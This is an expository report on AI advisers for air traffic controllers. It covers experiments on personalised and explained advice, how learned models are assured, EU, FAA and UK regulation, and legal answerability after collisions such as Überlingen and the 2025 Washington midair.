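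The controllers received three kinds of advice. Personal advice imitated the individual controller, group advice imitated the controllers as a whole, and optimised advice was designed to find a short, safe path regardless of their preferences. The display had three levels of explanation. The simplest showed only a line for the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the fullest also included text giving the intended distance between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two traffic scenarios.

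Conformance had no consistent effect:

| Simulation | Advice that controllers agreed with more | Advice that they agreed with less |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy, scenario B | No clear overall difference | No clear overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | Personal, optimised | Group |
| Sweden, scenario B | Personal, group | Optimised |

Part of the reason is that the personal advice did not closely match how each controller solved conflicts. The researchers had too few examples to train a reliable model of each controller, so they built the advice from patterns in the controller's earlier solutions, and most controllers' solutions varied. In scenario A, the Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the personal advice was.

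The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a gap of 6.6 or 7.7 miles between the aircraft, depending on the scenario. In Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10 miles. Controllers whose usual gap was close to the target generally responded better. Conformance therefore seems to matter, but a controller may care more about how much room the software leaves than about which aircraft it turns.

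Despite the expected benefit, the explanations had no significant overall effect, and acceptance tended to be lower with more explanation. Westin and colleagues suggest that the text made it easier for controllers to notice when the software's target gap differed from their own. In the second Italian scenario, with the fullest explanation, controllers who usually left a gap similar to the software's typically kept the proposed distance exactly, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 miles.

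This was a failure by the project's original expectation, but an explanation is useful if it helps controllers find what they disagree with. The researchers concluded that the aim should be an informed decision, whether or not the controller accepts the advice. MAHALO cannot show whether decisions improved, because a controller who changed a 10-mile gap to 8 was choosing between two safe options.

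### What an explanation can contain

An explanation for descending aircraft A could include four kinds of information:

- The conflict: "A and B pass 4.2 miles apart in 4.6 minutes."
- The rejected options: "Turning A right would put it in conflict with D."
- The uncertainty: "If B flies 30 knots slower, they pass 2.6 miles apart."
- The rule applied: "For two aircraft crossing at the same level, descend one of them."

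If the software shows that it rejected a turn because of aircraft D, a controller who has just moved D out of the way will see that it used old data. The rule it applied can also show that it has misread the situation, for example if aircraft B has already begun to climb.

The four sentences have 43 words in total, which take about 11 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. That is twice as long as the Shannon controllers typically took to respond to an advisory. At 45 proposals an hour, a controller would spend more than eight minutes of each hour reading instead of looking at the traffic. If only 16 seconds remain for a decision, as in the earlier example of a late proposal, reading the explanation would take up most of them.

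Controllers want explanations mainly when they have time. For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about an imaginary AI adviser in a busy sector. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Yet they ranked these two purposes as the least important to their work and generally ranked safety first.

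When the advice matched their own assessment, all eight controllers said they would accept it, and seven saw no need for an explanation. Skipping the explanation saves time, but if the controller and the software made the same mistake, the controller would probably not ask for the information that could reveal it. When they disagreed with the advice, only about half wanted to know the reason for it. One said an advisory usually needed no explanation once it had been rejected.

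For live traffic, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant aircraft or show a few keywords. They wanted fuller explanations afterwards, with a replay of the radar picture. Pham, Ali and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, arguing that when time is short, explanations mostly help people understand the system better in future.

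Tests of displays support keeping explanations short. Fennedy and colleagues describe ARTIMATION, a European project that compared three displays for resolving conflicts. One showed only the proposed solution, another coloured the good and bad alternatives, and a third added a timeline and a less efficient option. Controllers preferred the display with no explanation. Hurter, Degas and colleagues likewise concluded in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024) that explanations are not always necessary. Preference is an imperfect guide, however, because controllers may dislike information that slows them down even if it would help them catch a rare error.

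### When an explanation persuades without informing

Suppose one advisory in 100 is unsafe. Without explanations, controllers accept 80% of the safe advisories and 20% of the unsafe ones. With fluent, confident explanations, they accept 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones. The overall acceptance rate rises from about 79% to 95%, but the number of unsafe advisories that controllers accept also rises, from two to six in every 1,000 advisories issued.

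An explanation can have this effect if it contains nothing the controller could check. "Descend A to maintain safe separation from B" sounds like a reason, but the same words could equally accompany a descent into the path of a third aircraft. To find out whether explanations inform controllers, researchers would need to attach them to both right and wrong advice and see whether controllers get better at telling the two apart.

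The risk is greater if one program gives the advice and another explains it. For example, a language model could explain a neural network's choice of turn as a way to avoid a storm, when the network had no weather data. Avoiding the storm might be a good reason to turn, but it would not be why the network chose the turn, so the explanation would not help anyone predict what the network will do next time.

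Two of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed liked the idea that AI could write a report "in a way that protects me". The wish is understandable after an incident, but investigators need a record made at the time of the decision, and a justification written afterwards could mislead them.

Project Bluebird's agent Mallard, which picks remedies from a ranked list and simulates them, avoids this problem by design. Kent and colleagues explain that every instruction stays linked to its manoeuvre and to the condition that triggers it. If a controller asked why Mallard was turning an aircraft back to its route, the answer could be that the turn was the last step of a lane change to avoid another flight, and that the two aircraft were now more than 5 miles apart. Mallard would have used the same facts to decide when to give the instruction.

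A traceable reason can still be based on a wrong altitude, so the explanation should include the important inputs so that the controller can compare them with the screen or check them with the pilot. Mallard may reject many plans before it finds a safe one. A busy controller needs only the final plan and perhaps the best alternative, while engineers and investigators could use the whole record.

### How controllers judge a tool they know

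Bluebird's researchers have begun to test explanations with the agents Hawk and Falcon. Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while they watched the agents handle simulated traffic. The display highlighted the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to a chosen flight and, for Falcon, also drew the planned paths.

From the highlighting, the controllers found that Hawk was treating a slowly overtaking aircraft as a risk. They could see which flight the agent had misjudged, rather than just that its instruction seemed odd. With Falcon, the difficulty was the amount of information. One comment was that it was "a lot to interpret", since the display also showed Falcon's intentions for all the other flights.

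Understanding the agents did not always make the controllers trust them more. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, the controllers became increasingly negative about it. If their criticism was correct, this loss of trust was a good outcome. These findings are preliminary and come from controllers who were observing, so they do not show whether the same displays would help a controller who had to accept or reject advice while handling traffic.

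Controllers already make such judgments about their current tools. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed two British operations rooms and interviewed controllers for *Trust & Air Traffic Control*. The controllers knew from experience and colleagues which unusual cases a tool handled badly. They used their understanding of how a tool worked, compared it with other tools when in doubt, and followed their training never to rely on tools alone.

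The controllers judged colleagues in a similar way. With an experienced colleague whose style they knew, they might leave some things unsaid and use shortcuts that saved fuel or time. With someone newly qualified, they were more formal and cautious, but they could still count on a basic level of skill because the newcomer had passed the same training and assessment as everyone else.

A new AI adviser would lack this history. A centre could provide some of it by showing controllers the adviser's known failures before they use it and telling them when an update changes its behaviour. Without such notice, controllers could keep checking for a weakness that the developers had fixed while missing a new one. Controllers could also learn a system's limits by helping to test it, but the American controllers' union says it did not have that opportunity with SMART.

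### Familiar advice or different advice

Advice that resembles the controller's own solution is quicker to check, because the controller has often considered it already. It is also easier for colleagues to anticipate. One controller told Fennedy and colleagues that there was no room for creativity in live operations, because it could make a team member unpredictable.

The more closely software imitates a controller, the less it adds. It could reduce the work of entering an instruction, but it would be unlikely to suggest a shorter route that the controller had overlooked. It might also make the same errors. Suppose the controller and the software each choose an unsafe solution once in 1,000 conflicts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same conflict once in a million. If the software had learned half of the controller's errors, both would be wrong once in 2,000,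 or 500 times as often. Errors are never fully independent, since some conflicts are difficult for everyone, but imitation increases the overlap.

Controllers can also trust software too much because its advice resembles their own decisions. Westin warns that personalised advice can influence acceptance regardless of how well the system performs. A controller might take the familiar style as a sign of competence, even if the software predicted aircraft climbs poorly.

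A sensible compromise is for the software to imitate controllers in matters of preference but not safety. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust some settings, such as the preferred gap between aircraft, while the software optimises the rest. One controller could ask for 8 miles and another for 10, but neither could ask for less than the minimum separation.

*Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control* proposes also using a model of the controller's preferences to explain why the software is recommending a different action from the one they would usually choose. The software could display, "You would usually turn A right, but D is now in the way." This message takes about three seconds to read and gives the controller the one fact that might change their decision. It would work only if the model were accurate, which MAHALO found difficult to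 achieve.

### Building the plan together

Asking controllers for their own plan first could help keep them in practice, and the software would not have to guess their preferences. Suppose a controller suggests turning aircraft A ten degrees to the right. The software simulates the turn and reports that A would pass 8.8 miles from aircraft B but come too close to aircraft D seven minutes later. It then shows two ways to fix the plan, with the drawbacks of each. The controller knows that D's pilot has just asked to descend, so he or she approves the descent and keeps the turn.

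The final plan combines a fact that only the controller had with a calculation that the software did better. The plan is familiar to the controller because it began as their own idea, and the software can still flag problems with it. This is the main attraction of hybrid designs over a single proposal that the controller can only accept or reject.

Several research groups have proposed versions of this approach. Pham and colleagues want the person and the AI to work as one unit, with roles that change with the situation and the controller making the final decision. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes a cycle in which either the person or the AI can suggest an option and the other checks it, with examples from aviation, railways and power grids.

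*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) cites GridOptions, a tool already used in a power grid control room. It presents evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. The operator has to compare them, which should discourage both automatic acceptance and automatic refusal. The list still influences the decision, because an operator may not think of a good option the software left out.

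Lack of time is the main obstacle to joint planning in air traffic control. A controller resolving the conflict between aircraft A and B might manage only one or two exchanges with the software before having to act. Joint planning would suit slower decisions better. Mussi and colleagues give the example of supervisors deciding when to split a busy sector in two or merge quiet ones. They often know the expected traffic and available staff in advance, so they could compare several plans.

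Software that sometimes proposes, sometimes checks and sometimes acts could also confuse controllers. A busy controller may assume it has checked a plan when it has not. The display would need to show which parts of the plan the software had tested, and with what data.

These proposals still need testing with planted errors. Researchers could compare controllers who give a plan first, controllers who see a single recommendation, and controllers who see several options. They could then count how many good recommendations each group refused and how many unsafe clearances it issued.

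## What regulators require before a system is used

Before a control centre uses software that proposes instructions, someone has to decide that it is safe enough. Regulators and developers have long-established methods for deciding this for conventional software. These methods work poorly for software that learned its behaviour from data, and most of the rules meant to address this problem are still proposals.

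### Why a learned model is hard to check

Conventional safety software starts from written requirements. For example, a conflict alert might be required to warn the controller if two aircraft at the same level will pass within 5 nautical miles of each other in the next two minutes. Engineers write code to meet each requirement and record which lines implement it. Testers then simulate one pair of aircraft passing at 4.9 miles and another at 5.1, and check that the software warns only about the first. For critical software, they also check that their tests have run every line, because an untested line could contain an undetected error.

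This process can fail, as it did with the NATS requirement on duplicate waypoint names. But an auditor who had looked for code implementing that requirement could have found that the code was missing.

Suppose a neural network predicts how fast an airliner will climb. Its code multiplies and adds millions of numbers, called weights, whose values come from training. Nearly every line runs for every flight, so a single test can run nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing. No single weight represents the rule that heavy aircraft climb more slowly, so an auditor has nowhere to look for it. The network may be wrong about loaded cargo jets because its training data contained few of them, and nobody could discover that by reading the code.

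In 2021, EASA proposed "learning assurance", which would shift the checks to the data and the learning process, according to Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback initial regulatory guidance machine learning algorithms aircraft systems* (2021). EASA thought the hardest part would be guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample performs adequately on data it wasn't trained on.

### Evidence that can replace line-by-line checking

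Developers can begin by defining the operating domain, the conditions in which they intend the model to work. For the climb predictor, these might include the aircraft type, altitude, temperature, wind and length of flight. If each of these five is divided into ten categories, there are 100,000 combinations. A million past flights would provide an average of ten examples of each, but most flights would fall into the common combinations, leaving many others with none. The model could therefore be unreliable for a rare aircraft type on a very hot day, even if its training data included that type and that temperature separately.

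In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) identifies this step as a main weakness of EASA's guidance. Developers must define the conditions for the whole system, then for its AI component, then for each neural network inside it, and show how the three correspond. EASA sets objectives for this work, but no regulatory guidelines cover which tools and methods to use.

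The data must also represent what the developers think they represent. If an aircraft levelled off because a controller told it to, and the training data omit the instruction, the model may learn that this type of aircraft climbs slowly. The test flights must be separate from the training flights, preferably from different days. Two flights on the same afternoon share the same wind, so training a model on one and testing it on the other would overstate its accuracy.

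Test results need confidence limits. Suppose conflict detection software misses three of 3,000 conflicts that were new to it. Its measured miss rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.26%, at 95% confidence. If only 60 of the conflicts happened near thunderstorms and the software found them all, the test shows only that it misses fewer than about 5% of such conflicts, at the same confidence level. Software with a good overall score can therefore still have a serious weakness in the conditions where a controller most needs help.

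Testing alone cannot prove that a failure is extremely rare. Aviation's strictest category, "extremely improbable", means that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours of operation. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

Developers add safeguards around the AI model. A monitor can switch the model off when traffic falls outside its operating domain, for example when an unfamiliar aircraft type appears. A separate conventional program can check each proposed instruction against all nearby aircraft. If the model proposes one unsafe descent in 1,000 and the checker stops 99% of them, one proposal in 100,000 is unsafe and still reaches the controller. This assumes the model and the checker do not share an error, such as the same wrong altitude.

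The software also needs a safe fallback, such as showing conflicts without proposing solutions. The fallback works only if the controller is ready to take over, which is doubtful after months of relying on the software's advice.

EASA links the amount of evidence needed to how much people rely on the software. In its paper for the September 2026 conference, it argued that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. If people rely on the output without such checks, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By that reasoning, a controller's approval should not count as verification if the controller has only 16 seconds to give it.

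### How the AI Act reaches air traffic control

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Many products must meet these requirements directly. For aviation, Article 108 of the Act instead amended the EU's main aviation regulation, so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI systems that are "safety components".

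Air navigation service providers and their suppliers would therefore meet these requirements as aviation rules, and aviation authorities would enforce them. This avoids having two regulators judge the same system by different standards. But the phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission room to adapt the requirements, and providers' practical duties depend on rules that are still to come, because Article 108 itself does not specify them.

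In July 2026, the EU extended the obligation to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the official description of this change as a "technical correction" that leaves existing aviation authorities in charge. Two of the articles are in the part on air traffic controllers, so future rules on their licences and training may have to reflect the AI requirements.

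The same law also narrows the meaning of "safety component", which could matter more. According to the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify.

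Software that proposes turns to keep aircraft apart should clearly meet the definition, even though it assists a user. A European equivalent of SMART might not, if its maker described its purpose as reducing delays, as American officials have described SMART's. It could still affect safety, because a bad plan could overload a sector. Europe's ordinary air traffic safety rules would limit the harm from this gap, because they apply to new equipment whether or not it contains AI.

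### EASA's proposed specifications

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could apply across aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for each area, including air traffic management.

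The drone website 120mAGL describes the contents in *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. The specifications cover EASA's Levels 1 and 2, from AI that helps people gather information to AI that acts under their supervision. They exclude systems that:

- could cause a catastrophe if they failed
- continue learning while in use
- combine different kinds of AI and have a high safety impact
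- verify other work without an independent human check.

The third exclusion could affect ARGOS, the Maastricht prototype. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* defines hybrid AI as a mixture of techniques such as machine learning and hand-written logic. ARGOS would fit that definition because it predicts climbs with machine learning and chooses instructions with hand-written rules. If EASA judged its safety impact to be high, ARGOS could fall outside the specifications, even though separating these two tasks makes it easier to check than a single network that does both.

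The proposal concentrates on models that learn from fixed datasets, and it also leaves reinforcement learning, which some experimental conflict solvers use, for later. In June 2026, EASA added reinforcement learning and rule-based AI to its draft guidance, but that guidance is not binding.

Under the proposal, the developer of a system it covers first classifies each hazard by severity, from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no safety effect), and estimates how likely it is. Severity and likelihood together determine an assurance level, and a higher risk requires stronger evidence.

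The requirements for human oversight cover how the person and the AI work together, including how they share an understanding of the situation, divide tasks and manage errors. 120mAGL gives the example of an assistant that suggests how to resolve conflicts. It would have to explain its reasoning clearly and let the controller override it immediately. A "Why?" button might meet the requirement for an explanation, but that would not show that its answers help controllers catch bad advice.

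Organisations would also have to document how they comply, including their risk assessments and human oversight. This follows the AI Act's articles on technical documentation and record-keeping. The record-keeping article requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For a proposed descent, a useful log would contain the aircraft data the software used, the model version, the advice, and what the controller did with it. Without the model version, engineers might later test a different model from the one that gave the advice.

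EASA's idea of ethics covers personal privacy, unfair bias, environmental impact and the risk that people lose their skills, according to Waller's slides from November 2025. Privacy matters for CODA, the assistant that estimates a controller's mental state from sensors, because the readings could reveal who was tired or stressed. The slides also move over-reliance on AI from ethics to human factors, which seems sensible because researchers can measure how often controllers accept bad advice.

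The consultation ran until 10 February 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that European pilots objected to "black box" systems. In September, EASA still described the specifications as a proposal, and its list of recent work included neither a final version nor the second proposal. European developers therefore had a detailed indication of what EASA wanted but no binding AI specifications to meet. Waller's timetable shows this phase of EASA's work continuing into 2027.

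### How the proposal joins the equipment rules

An AI adviser would also have to meet the EU's existing rules for air traffic equipment. Three regulations cover different parts of the process:

- Regulation 2023/1769 covers the approval of organisations that design or produce the equipment.
- Regulation 2023/1768 covers the equipment itself. Depending on its function, it needs a certificate, a declaration that its design complies, or a simpler statement of compliance.
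- Regulation 2017/373 covers the air navigation service provider that puts the equipment into use.

A company that builds software to advise controllers on separation needs approval as a designer. The software also needs a certificate from EASA, because equipment used to separate aircraft is in the strictest category. A control centre that buys the software must then assess the safety of the change and notify its national authority, which can review the assessment. For software that only helps plan traffic flow, a statement of compliance can replace the certificate, but the centre must still assess the change.

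The centre's assessment is especially important for AI because Regulation 2017/373 treats people, procedures and equipment as one "functional system". A certified product could still be unsafe in a centre that has not trained its controllers to use it.

EASA plans to add its AI requirements to this structure instead of creating a separate approval. Its rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists all three regulations among those EASA intends to amend, along with the one on controller licensing. In a separate task, EASA consulted on updated specifications for ground equipment between December 2025 and March 2026.

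### The FAA as operator and overseer

In the United States, the FAA runs air traffic control and also oversees its safety. The Air Traffic Organization provides the service and the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service supervises it, and both report to the FAA's administrator. The overseers have close access to the system and the people who run it, but an administrator who has promised to launch a tool quickly is also in charge of the office that might object. In Britain, NATS runs the service and a separate organization, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), regulates it.

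The FAA approves changes mainly through safety risk management, which has five steps. Staff describe the system, identify hazards, analyse the risk of each one, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if necessary. For SMART, one hazard would be a wrong storm forecast that sends ten extra flights into a busy sector. Staff would estimate how serious the result could be and how often it might happen. They could then limit how many flights one recommendation may add to a sector. Managers sign to accept the remaining risk, and the oversight office must approve the safeguards against any hazard initially rated high-risk.

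This process can handle AI, but estimating likelihood is difficult. Engineers can use years of failure records to estimate how often a radar breaks down. A new forecasting model has no such history, and its performance in September's weather may be a poor guide to its performance in January's. The FAA has not published an assessment showing how it dealt with this problem for SMART.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA says it wants to introduce AI gradually, starting where the risks are low, and to rely on industry standards where it can. It also wants people to treat AI as a tool rather than a person, so that responsibility stays with humans. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. It can test learned AI before approving it, but learning AI could behave differently after the tests.

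The roadmap sets no requirements for developers, and the FAA does not appear to have followed it with AI specifications as detailed as EASA's. The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, adopted a general AI policy in July (DOT, 2026). The policy requires more oversight of AI that staff use often or that has a greater impact. It also requires staff to move official records from AI tools into approved record systems.

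Under the policy, the department destroys the prompts and outputs of generative AI after seven days, which could cause problems for investigators. SMART is a forecasting system, so this rule may not cover its recommendations. But if a traffic manager asked a language model to summarise a recommendation, and nobody saved the summary as an official record, the summary could be destroyed before investigators knew they needed it.

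### Whether SMART is "high-impact"

Federal agencies must also follow White House rules on their own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set these rules in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for safety-critical functions in traffic control.

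Agencies have to test such systems before using them, assess their likely effects and monitor them afterwards. They must also train the people who operate them, provide human oversight and seek feedback from users. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in some circumstances, but has to document the reasons.

The FAA does not appear to have said publicly whether SMART is high-impact. On balance, the label seems to fit, partly because crowded sectors can affect safety. The FAA could argue otherwise, since traffic managers make the decisions and controllers keep aircraft apart. That argument is weaker if managers usually adopt SMART's recommendations with little change, because the recommendations would then be the main basis for their decisions.

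Under that label, the FAA would have had to finish its testing and impact assessment before staff used SMART with real traffic, unless it had a waiver. It would also have had to seek feedback from users, although it could have counted only traffic managers as users.

The government's next AI inventory may settle the question. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually, even if it belongs to a category they could otherwise leave out. That guidance covers 2025, before the FAA awarded the SMART contract.

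### Britain and the industry standard

Britain kept Regulation 2017/373 when it left the EU, so NATS still has to assess changes to its systems, and the CAA can choose which changes to review. The EU's later rules on certifying equipment do not apply in Britain. Selective review can leave out a system that later fails, as happened with NATS's flight-plan software.

The CAA's 2024 AI strategy uses five principles that the British government set for regulators in general: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to challenge decisions. These principles identify what a developer should consider, but they do not set test requirements such as how many conflicts a system must solve. The CAA has also placed EASA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* (2022) on its consultation website. EASA wrote this special condition because the certification specifications for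 small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explanations or ethics. It applies to aircraft, so an AI system that advises controllers would still need its own criteria.

Regulators hope that an industry standard will supply some of the missing detail. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and SAE International, an engineering body based in the United States, are writing one together for safety-related aeronautical products that use AI. It is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A shared standard could let a company prepare one set of evidence for several regulators.

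The standard was still in progress when EASA published its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in 2024, and Waller's slides showed the joint committee as a working group in November 2025. Until the standard is finished, EASA's guidance allows developers to discuss their own methods with the agency. This lets projects continue, but two companies could reach different agreements about what counts as enough evidence.

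### The regimes compared

| | Who approves | Main evidence | What the person must be able to do | What must be logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, current rules | EASA certifies equipment used for separation; the national authority may review its introduction | Equipment specifications and the provider's safety assessment | Use the system safely after training | Radio and surveillance data, with no special rule for AI advice |
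| EU, proposed AI rules | The same aviation authorities | The above, plus AI risk level, data quality and model tests | Understand the advice and override it | Technical documentation and AI records based on the AI Act |
| US, FAA process | Air traffic managers accept the risk; the oversight office approves safeguards against high-risk hazards | Safety risk assessment | Keep aircraft separated whatever the software recommends | The safety assessment and operational recordings |
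| US, high-impact AI | The agency that uses the AI | Testing before use, an impact assessment and monitoring | Oversee the system and intervene, after training | An entry in the public inventory and the agency's official records |
| UK | The CAA may review the change | The provider's safety assessment | Use the system safely after training | Radio and surveillance data, with no special rule for AI advice |

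The EU proposal is the most specific about AI, but it is not yet in force. The American high-impact rules already apply, but they cover all government AI, from benefit claims to medical devices, and leave each agency to define good performance. All the regimes give a person some form of control, but they are much less specific about how to show that the person can use it.

### Testing the controller and the software together

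A regulator might assume that more accurate software will always make the control room safer. This can be wrong if one program's errors are harder to notice. Suppose two programs each give 10,000 advisories:

| | Program P | Program Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advisories | 100 | 50 |
| Share that controllers catch | 95% | 40% |
| Unsafe clearances issued | 5 | 30 |

Controllers issue six times as many unsafe clearances with Q as with P, even though Q makes half as many mistakes and would score better in a test of the software alone. P's mistakes are obvious, such as turning an aircraft straight towards another, while Q's look reasonable.

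Haneda is an example of this difference. The runway warning appeared, but none of the controllers recalled seeing it. A test that checked only whether the warning appeared would have counted this as a success.

Existing rules allow for testing controllers and AI systems together. The EU's definition of a "functional system" includes people, and FAA safety assessments consider the people who use a system as well as its equipment. EASA also expects evidence about the human role in abnormal conditions. However, none of these regulators appears to require that controllers catch a minimum share of unsafe advisories. A developer could show that the display has an explanation and an override button, and that controllers have completed their training, without measuring whether controllers refuse bad advice.

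A useful joint test can be fairly small, although developers could object that such tests are slow and expensive because they take hours of controllers' time, while software alone can work through millions of simulated conflicts. If controllers refuse all of 29 planted unsafe advisories, the developer can be 95% confident that they would accept fewer than about 10% of similar ones. If one advisory in 100 is unsafe, the test needs 2,900 advisories. At 45 an hour, that is about 64 hours of simulation, or four hours each for 16 controllers. More controllers would be better, since one person's decisions are not fully independent of each other.

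If tests of the software show that fewer than one advisory in 1,000 is unsafe, and the joint test shows that controllers accept fewer than one in ten of those, the results together suggest that fewer than one advisory in 10,000 leads to an unsafe clearance. This estimate holds only if the planted errors resemble the software's real ones, so test designers should take the planted errors from failures in the large software tests instead of inventing errors that are easy to spot. The joint test should also include heavy traffic, when controllers have the least time to check advisories.

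Retraining the model may remove old errors and introduce new ones, so the joint result can go out of date. The developer could run both versions on the same 10,000 recorded conflicts and find where their advice differs. If the new version made only a few new mistakes, all of them obvious, a short repeat test might be enough. If its new mistakes looked reasonable, the centre should test its controllers again before using the update.

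## Who is answerable when advice leads to harm

Testing controllers and software together can make an accident less likely but cannot rule one out. After an accident, bereaved families may seek compensation and prosecutors may look for a crime. The employer has to decide whether the controller should keep working, and the public will want an explanation. Each process has its own rules and standard of proof, and different people can be held answerable in each.

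### Four kinds of answerability

| Kind | Question | Who may bear it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Who pays for the harm? | State, service provider, manufacturer, airline | Damages or a settlement |
| Criminal guilt | Did someone commit an offence? | Controller, supervisor, manager, and in some countries a company | Fine or prison sentence |
| Professional discipline | Should this person keep doing the job? | Controller, supervisor | Retraining, or loss of licence or job |
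| Public accountability | Who must explain the failure and correct it? | Service provider, regulator, government | Investigation, hearings, new rules |

An FAA controller who makes a careless mistake on duty does not normally pay damages, because federal law makes the government the defendant instead. The controller could still lose their job. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if none of its staff were careless. A criminal conviction usually requires carelessness or worse.

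### Überlingen in three countries' courts

In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed the controller's order to descend instead of their TCAS advisory to climb. The later court cases involved a state, the managers of a service provider and two manufacturers.

Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany, although the Swiss company Skyguide had been controlling the aircraft. In July 2006, the regional court in Konstanz held Germany liable for Skyguide's errors, because air traffic control in German airspace was the German state's task and the court found no valid agreement transferring it to Switzerland. The ruling suggests that a state can remain liable after it lets someone else run the service, but Germany appealed, and the two sides settled in 2013 before a higher court had decided the point.

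In September 2007, a Swiss court in Bülach convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. It gave three of them suspended prison sentences, fined the fourth, and acquitted four other employees. The controller on duty never stood trial because a man whose wife and two children died in the collision had killed him in 2004.

Families of passengers also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the companies behind the TCAS equipment. An American court declined to hear the case, so the families sued in Barcelona, the Tupolev's destination. They won in 2010 and again on appeal in 2012, and Spain's Supreme Court rejected the companies' final appeal in 2015. The Spanish courts applied American state law on defective products.

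The advice to the Tupolev's crew to climb was correct, and they would probably have survived if they had followed it. But the dispute also covered the instructions supplied with the equipment and the software's failure to reverse the other aircraft's advisory when the Tupolev kept descending. The maker of an AI adviser could face a similar claim if the system gave correct advice but responded badly when a user refused it.

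### Two controllers convicted in Japan

On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan meant to tell Japan Airlines Flight 958 to descend, but gave the order to Flight 907. The trainee's supervisor did not correct the mistake. Flight 907's collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued an advisory to climb, but its captain followed the controller and descended. Flight 958 was also descending, following its own TCAS advisory. Flight 907's captain saw the other jet and dived beneath it, injuring about 100 people on board.

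Prosecutors charged the trainee and the supervisor with professional negligence. The Tokyo District Court acquitted both in 2006, but the High Court convicted them in 2008. It sentenced the trainee to 12 months in prison and the supervisor to 18, both suspended for three years. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in October 2010, with one judge dissenting. Under Japanese law, civil servants generally lose their jobs if they receive a prison sentence, even a suspended one, so the convictions also determined how the two were disciplined.

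The controllers argued that the captain's decision to disobey TCAS had broken the causal link between their mistake and the injuries. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the rules at the time did not clearly tell pilots to put TCAS first. Today's rules do, so the same defence would be stronger now. A similar argument could arise over an AI adviser.

### The alert before the Washington collision

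On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The tower's conventional software warned the controller, who had no AI adviser.

The jet was circling to land on runway 33 while the helicopter followed a route along the Potomac River. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported seeing the jet and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. Under visual separation, pilots keep clear of an aircraft they can see, and FAA guidance sets no minimum distance.

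The controller in the DCA midair collision was handling 12 aircraft, both airplanes and helicopters. In the last two minutes before the collision, the controller and the aircraft exchanged 29 radio transmissions, about one every four seconds, according to Homendy (2026) in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

The conflict alert came on 26 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). It sounded a tone, flashed "CA" beside both aircraft and listed them at the top of the screen. About six seconds later, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter, the controller asked the Black Hawk's crew whether they had the jet in sight. The controller then told the crew to pass behind it, but someone on the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again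 reported seeing the jet, and the controller again approved visual separation.

Six seconds is a fast response compared with the results of a study Homendy cites, in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect abnormal events. But the alert gave the controller little help in judging the danger, because the software displays the same alert for all three of its conflict detection methods, however serious the conflict is.

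Alerts were also common at this tower, with five in the last 18 minutes. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts are nuisances, so about four of those five might have needed no action. Friedman-Berg and colleagues estimated a much lower share, 44%, for terminal facilities. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) lists desensitisation among the board's concerns.

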